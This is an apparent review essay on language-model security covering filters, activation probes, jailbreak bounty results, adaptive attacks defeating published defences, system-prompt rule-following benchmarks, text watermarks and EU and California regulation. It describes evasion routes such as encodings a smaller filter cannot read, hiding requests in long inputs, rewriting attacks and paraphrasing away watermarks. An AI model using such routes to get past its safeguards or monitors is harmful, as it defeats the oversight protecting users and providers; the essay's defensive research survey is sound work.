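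### Can a smaller model guard a larger one?

A filter as large as the model it protects can double the cost of every request. A smaller filter would be much cheaper, but Zhu and colleagues leave open whether it would be safe.

The argument against smaller filters comes from Alexander Wei and colleagues' *Jailbroken* (2023). A model's safety training covers a much narrower range of text than the rest of its training, so many requests can be written in ways that the model understands but has never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues suggest "safety-capability parity", which *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) explains as making safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model itself. By the same reasoning, if a model can read a code that its filter can't, an attacker can use that code to get a request past the filter.

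Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) later made part of this argument mathematically precise in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They proved that, for some language models, attackers can easily construct harmful prompts that no efficient filter can tell from harmless ones. The proof assumes that certain problems are too hard to compute, a standard kind of assumption in cryptography. It shows that such models exist but leaves open how well filters can work on the models people actually use.

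Experiments do show that a filter's size matters. Jacob and colleagues trained six models of different sizes on the same data:

| Number of weights in the detector | Injections caught at 1% false alarms | Injections caught at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 61 million | 7.6% | 3.1% |
| 184 million | 43.2% | 31.5% |
| 223 million | 70.7% | 34.7% |
| 751 million | 55.6% | 40.6% |
| 1 billion | 67.3% | 30.8% |
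| 8 billion | 94.8% | 65.3% |

The largest detector was clearly the best and the smallest was nearly useless, but among the sizes in between, bigger models were not always better. The largest detector also did worse with less training data, catching only 62.0% at a 1% false alarm rate when trained on 1,000 examples instead of 20,000.

The Gemini tests show a similar pattern. Kramár and colleagues hid malicious requests in very long inputs, up to about a million tokens (words or parts of words). The small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 55.4% of them, and the larger Flash missed 6.1%. But the even larger Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13.4%, so extra ability did not help beyond a certain level.

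Anthropic has the best evidence that a smaller filter can work. In one of its systems, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and another about a third of that size guarded the much larger Claude Opus 4. Testers in a bounty programme found five serious vulnerabilities over 569,000 attempts, but none of the five produced detailed answers to all eight test questions. Experts outside the programme did find attacks that could produce them, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

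Those classifiers only had to recognise help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the developers could generate training examples for exactly that subject. So smaller models can moderate larger ones fairly safely when they are trained to filter a narrow subject. There is much less evidence that a small filter can enforce a broad set of rules against determined attackers.

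### The integrated firewall

A company that has the model's weights can also build defences into the model, which Zhu and colleagues call an integrated firewall. They suggest fine-tuning the model for safety on known attacks, as StruQ and Meta-SecAlign do, or monitoring its internal states for signs that something is wrong.

Jiao and Wagner helped to develop an early method close to this, described in *Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024). It relies on the observation that a model often comes close to refusing a harmful request even when it answers. Before writing the first word, the model assigns a score to every word or word part it might start with. "Sorry" tends to get a higher score when the request is harmful, even if the model picks another word. The detector combines these scores in a simple formula, which adds almost no computation because the model has to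 compute the scores anyway. Using Llama 2, it caught 42.5% of harmful prompts in one dataset while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless ones. At the same false alarm rate, LlamaGuard, a separate moderation model, caught 5.3%.

More recent systems look further inside. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. The simplest type computes

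$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and σ again turns the result into a value between 0 and 1. The output *p* is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful.

A probe takes little extra compute because it uses activations that the main model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe reading every layer of a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights.

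Training a probe to score an answer as the model writes it is harder, because the training examples are labeled only by whether the whole exchange was harmful. Suppose two answers share a harmless opening, but only one becomes dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe to score the opening at 50%, since it leads to harm half the time. Anthropic's method gives most weight to the places where the probe's harm score is highest, so the probe can rate the opening as safe and change its score later. The method also averages over 16 tokens at a time, so a single odd token doesn't set off an alarm.

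Anthropic's latest system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a probe and a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the classifier, and refusals depend on both scores together. This eases the base-rate problem, because a false alarm from the probe only triggers a second check. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. The earlier 2025 system had refused 0.38% and added 23% to computing costs. The new system used 3.5% as much computing power as a previous-generation filter.

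It also did well in security testing, where about 198,000 attempts over some 1,700 hours found one serious vulnerability. That is the lowest rate for any of the company's systems, but the number of vulnerabilities is small. At the older system's rate, the same number of attempts would have found about four.

On a fixed set of jailbreaks, the probe and the classifier combined did substantially better than either did alone. They also disagreed with each other more often than two separate classifiers did, so each caught attacks that the other missed. These results support the paper's suggestion that the two kinds of firewall might be stronger together.

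Google has put probes into user-facing versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes performed about as well as a language model used as a filter, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the most uncertain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced errors further, although the margins of error were wide. They weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

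A probe's design greatly affects how many attacks it misses. A simple probe that averaged over the whole input missed 99.1% of the attacks hidden in long inputs, because the harmful part was a small share of the text. A probe that looked for the most harmful short stretch missed 3.0%. But it missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had disguised by rewriting them, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

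It is less clear that internal states reveal much that the text doesn't. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to tell whether a user's hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors used activations from the original conversation, while others used activations from the same model rereading a slightly altered copy, for instance one with different formatting. Scores show how often a monitor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Monitors of the original conversation scored between 0.96 and 0.98 on questions with a user's hint. Across both tasks, they beat the best alternative by at most 0.014.

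The original activations helped more when rewording the input changed the model's behaviour, so they seem to contain some extra information. But most of the benefit came simply from having a capable model read the text. For now, the main advantage of an integrated firewall is probably that this reading takes almost no extra compute.

### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The attackers defeated all twelve, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of them. The twelve included StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and several detectors, but not Anthropic's classifiers.

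Zhu and colleagues expected defences to stay imperfect, but argued that making attacks harder is sometimes enough. This is compatible with the position of Nasr and colleagues, who gave their attackers plenty of computing power and explicitly did not study how hard each defence was to break. They still regard detectors as a "useful—but limited" part of a wider defence, because detectors stop some unsophisticated attacks. However, they don't accept a few days of computing time as real protection, and a defence that takes only that much computing to break won't deter a serious attacker.

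In Anthropic's tests, testers found four jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions against the older classifiers, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. They found one against the classifier that reads requests and answers together, after 100 hours, and none against the system with the probe. The newer systems were harder to break, but once someone posts a working jailbreak online, everyone else can copy it. Making attacks harder therefore helps much more if the provider also notices new attacks and blocks them quickly.

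### Monitoring and new threats

To deal with evolving threats, Zhu and colleagues advise developers to watch for unusual behaviour, keep track of new attacks, and design their systems so that they can add new defences later. A separate filter suits this approach. Piet and colleagues point out that retraining a frontier model is slow and expensive, so its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks, whereas developers can retrain a small detector within a week. Probes are also quick to train, but developers have to train new ones whenever the underlying model changes.

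*Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues, January 2026) describes a similar design, a single checkpoint with five layers between users and an application. The outer two layers limit traffic and check who the user is. The third checks the format of inputs and outputs, the fourth looks for harmful meaning in individual prompts, and the fifth follows the whole conversation. The firewall also checks an agent's tool calls and what the tools return. It can remove part of an answer or stop the model midway, which is less disruptive than blocking everything.

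The GAF design includes nearly all of the AI firewall proposed by Zhu and colleagues, including the record of each user's behaviour, but the GAF paper does not cite them. Both designs use ideas from the firewalls that protect ordinary networks and websites, so the resemblance may well be a coincidence. The newer GAF paper gives more detail on how to run such a system, for example by logging every decision and measuring the delay the checks add.

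All seven authors work for NeuralTrust, which sells this general type of product, and they report no experiments. They propose rating firewalls from one to five stars, with one star for each layer that a product fully covers. They recommend testing for missed attacks and false alarms, but the rating does not depend on the results, so a five-star firewall could still flag 10,000 harmless inputs to catch 99 attacks.

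## Guardrails, watermarks and regulation

### Why applications need their own rules

Safety training and filters mostly enforce rules chosen by the model's provider, such as refusing to help make weapons. Zhu and colleagues think it optimistic to expect providers to solve every security problem this way. A provider trains its model towards values that nearly everyone shares, but it cannot foresee what each application needs. For example, a shop will want to stop its chatbot from recommending a competitor, even though doing so violates none of those values.

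The paper uses "guardrails" to mean application-specific rules. Its example is a company's bot that may talk only about that company's products and must avoid other companies' products, religion and politics. The research problem is how to enforce these rules on a rented model that the developer cannot retrain.

The large AI companies now describe security in a similar way, at least for agents. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, calls it a shared responsibility and says that businesses deploying an agent should restrict its access, check its inputs and outputs, and monitor it for unusual behaviour. This position also suits the companies, because it makes their customers responsible for some failures.

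### Sampling several answers

The simplest method in the paper is best-of-K sampling. The application runs the model several times on the same prompt, a second model scores how well each answer follows the guardrail, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer.

If half of a bot's answers obey its rule and the answers are drawn independently, the probability that ten answers all break it is (1/2)<sup>10</sup>, or about 1 in 1,000. But the developer pays to generate and score ten answers and shows only one.

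Real bots will do worse than this because their failures cluster on particular prompts. If *p* is the chance that a single answer to a given prompt obeys the rule, the share of prompts on which all *K* answers fail is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^K\big]$$

where the average runs over all prompts. Suppose the bot always obeys on half of its prompts and never on the other half. Half of its answers still obey the rule, but ten draws now fail just as often as one. Most bots probably fall somewhere between these extremes, but a user who wants to break the rule will look for prompts where *p* is close to zero.

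The scoring model also makes mistakes, and a single answer it scores too highly can let a violation through. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests models that check text against a developer's own policy. Two of them did much better when they judged one rule at a time, with the relevant context already organised. They still fell short when a policy introduced its own concepts.

Controlled decoding is meant to achieve a similar effect with much less computation, because the model has to write only one answer. As the model writes, the method raises the scores of possible next words that are likely to lead to an acceptable answer and lowers the rest. The developer therefore needs some control over the scores at every step, which a customer with only black-box access does not have.

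### How well models follow a developer's rules

Developers usually put guardrails in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's messages. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), Mu, Lu and colleagues, including Wagner, tested how well this works.

They based their tests on 14 system prompts from real assistants on OpenAI's GPT Store and Hugging Face's HuggingChat, and added rules about staying on task. They wrote 239 test cases by hand, in which the user's request either fits the rules or plainly conflicts with them. In one, an assistant that writes sales emails is asked to email Tim Cook for help cancelling an Apple TV subscription. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the email, whereas GPT-4o replied that it only helps with sales. Another 504 cases try to distract the model with 5 to 20 worked examples of an unrelated task, such as translation.

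GPT-4o passed 65.3% of the handwritten cases and 54.6% of the distractor cases. The reasoning model o3-mini passed 83.3% and 81.5%. GPT-4o also judged the answers, and its verdicts matched the researchers' on 94% of a sample.

In a separate test, Mu and colleagues gave five models an adventure game with between 1 and 20 if-then rules. Pass rates approached zero as the number of rules rose, even though no user was attacking the game and no instructions conflicted. The real system prompts in their collection had 5.1 guardrails on average, and some had 20 or more.

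They also tried classifier-free guidance, a form of controlled decoding. The model scores each possible next word *w* twice, with and without the system prompt *s*, and then exaggerates the difference:

$$\log \hat p(w) = \log p(w \mid x) + \gamma\,\big[\log p(w \mid x, s) - \log p(w \mid x)\big]$$

Here *x* is the rest of the conversation. Setting γ to 1 gives the model's ordinary behaviour, and a higher value favours words that the system prompt makes more likely. This method takes roughly twice the computation of a normal answer instead of ten times. With Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the pass rate from 47.3% to 57.7% on the handwritten cases and from 61.9% to 78.8% on the distractors. After the researchers trained the model on pairs of good and bad answers, the method added at most three points on these tests. Before this training, having the model check and edit its own answers helped on both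 tests but hurt on two others.

Newer models follow system prompts much better. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini passed 82% of the same handwritten cases and 88% of the distractors. Training it to put the developer's instructions above the user's raised these scores to 89% and 95%. The training also slightly reduced the share of ordinary chats in which judges preferred the model to OpenAI's older o1, from 71% to 66%.

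In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 models on requests that contradict the system prompt. The models kept to the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average, and GPT 5.4 did so 98.3% of the time. Models followed rules limiting them to a permitted topic, which are closest to the Berkeley example, in 97.1% of cases, but followed a ban on using any tools in only 53.2%. When the system prompt also told the model to ignore attempts to override a rule, average compliance on a matched set of requests rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. Keeping a bot to the topic of its company's products therefore seems close to a solved problem for ordinary users, though these tests used single requests and not long conversations with a determined attacker.

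Models still have trouble following long lists of rules. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked models to write short essays that followed between 10 and 160 simple rules, such as words to include or avoid, and used a program to check the results. The table shows how often an essay met every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0.0% |
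| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0.0% |

Part of the decline is arithmetic, because a longer list gives the model more chances to break a rule. If Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably with 40 rules as with 20, it would have produced a perfect essay about 56% of the time (0.75 squared). It did so only 23.8% of the time, so it also followed individual rules less reliably. A developer with many strict rules should probably check as many as possible with ordinary code, which can find a banned word every time.

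Providers still cannot foresee every application's rules, as the paper argued, but they can train a model to obey whatever rules the developer writes. This meets much of the need, but it works less well when instructions come from many sources with different levels of authority, as can happen in a complex agent. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), the best of thirteen models resolved only 42.7% of such cases correctly.

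### How text watermarks work

Guardrails control what a model writes. Watermarks are meant to make AI-generated text identifiable, which is useful for combating plagiarism and misinformation and for keeping such text out of training data.

A text watermark hides a signal in the choice of words. A scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023 uses a secret key and the preceding word to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, and the model slightly favours green words. After "the film was", for example, "slow" might be green and "dull" red. The division changes from word to word, so readers see no pattern.

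Anyone with the key can count the green words. Text written without the key should contain about half, so for *g* green words out of *n* the test is

$$z = \frac{g - n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}}$$

which gives the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance. With 140 green words out of 200, *z* is about 5.7, and chance would produce such a result less than once in ten million texts. With 35 out of 50, the proportion is the same, but chance would produce it about once in 300 texts. That is too often for a university that checks thousands of essays.

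Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude uses a different method, a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. A model normally uses a random number to choose between suitable words. SynthID-Text derives that number from the key and the last few words instead, so it doesn't systematically favour any word. When Google DeepMind tried it on some of Gemini's traffic, user ratings showed no statistically significant change. The signal is weaker in factual passages and code, where the model has fewer free choices.

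### Watermarks or classifiers?

The alternative is to train a classifier to recognise AI text by its style. Zhu and colleagues suspect this is no longer worth researching, because text from better models will be harder to recognise and models' style keeps changing. Classifiers can also be biased against text that isn't in English. Zhu and Jiao were not neutral on this question, because they had co-written a paper on watermarking in December 2023.

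Their objections are reasonable, but a watermark has a narrower use than a classifier. Claude's watermark can show that Claude probably helped to produce a text, but it cannot show that a person wrote it or detect text from another company's model. A classifier might recognise text from any model, including one with no watermark.

Text watermarks are also easy to remove. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), paraphrasing erased SynthID's mark from 58 of the 59 texts in which the detector had found it. Before paraphrasing, the detector had found the mark in only 20% of the watermarked texts. Its false positive rate was 5.4%, which would mean wrongly flagging 54 of every 1,000 essays by students who wrote their own work. The tests used an open-source version of SynthID, so the companies' own versions may do better. But *VOW* (2026) also found that none of the schemes it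 tested remained reliably detectable after another language model paraphrased the text.

Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes its watermark. A developer has already released a tool that he says does this, according to CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow. Watermarks are therefore more useful for labelling text when people are open about using AI than for catching people who hide it.

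### The paper's open problems with watermarks

Open models are probably the most serious problem that Zhu and colleagues list. The watermarks described above are added when the model picks a word and are not contained in its weights, so someone who downloads a model can run it with ordinary random numbers and get unmarked text. They can also use it to paraphrase marked text from a closed model. A closed model used for paraphrasing could at least add its own watermark.

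Another idea in the paper, which has made more progress, is to authenticate human work, for instance by having cameras sign the photos they take. An open standard called C2PA lets a camera or program attach a signed note to a file saying where it came from. Camera makers and photo-editing software use the standard, and so does Claude when it produces images. But according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, taking a screenshot or saving the file in another format can strip the note, so a missing signature proves very little. A signed photo is also better evidence of human work than a signed essay would be, because a person can copy out AI text by hand.

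The paper also calls for a single watermarking method that all providers accept. About 190 signatories, including Anthropic and several other major AI companies, have joined an EU code of practice on marking AI content, but providers have not agreed on how to mark it. Each provider that marks text uses its own key, and possibly its own method, so a fact-checker may have to ask several companies about one suspicious text. Claude's text detector is in private preview, open mainly to organisations such as regulators, news media and researchers. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) noted that OpenAI's marking mostly covered images and audio, not text.

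### Regulation and licensing

Zhu and colleagues draw their main lesson on regulation from the "crypto wars" of the 1990s, when the US government restricted exports of strong encryption and promoted systems that would let it read encrypted messages. They conclude that overly strict national rules can hold back useful technology without preventing much harm, and they apply this to both proprietary and open models. Proprietary models are easier to regulate because few companies make them, while open models allow uncontrolled changes but help research, including safety research. Zhu and colleagues call for a balance but don't specify what it should be.

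It also suggests that governments might license companies that develop LLMs, to make them more accountable. But a licence would be easiest to enforce against a few large domestic companies, and people could still download open models from abroad, much as they could download encryption software.

The EU has since turned watermarking from a research direction into a legal duty. Article 50 of its AI Act requires providers to ensure that synthetic text, images, audio and video are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, explains that an amending law gave older systems four more months. That period ended on 2 December. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide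 turnover, whichever is higher.

Some critics objected that watermarks would make AI writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters had set a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, after talking to major providers (Uuk, 2026, *The Watermarking Era*). Detection is also least reliable in short texts, so exempting them does little to weaken it.

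In the United States, a California law that CREATe describes as very similar took effect on the same day as the EU duty.

The EU has also partly followed the paper's advice to keep rules up to date. It began to ban AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent on 2 December 2026. The European Commission holds that the Act's existing definitions cover AI agents. Rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, by which time the technology may have changed considerably.

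The EU's AI Act and the California law both let companies develop and sell language models without a government licence, provided they meet certain duties, such as marking what the models produce.
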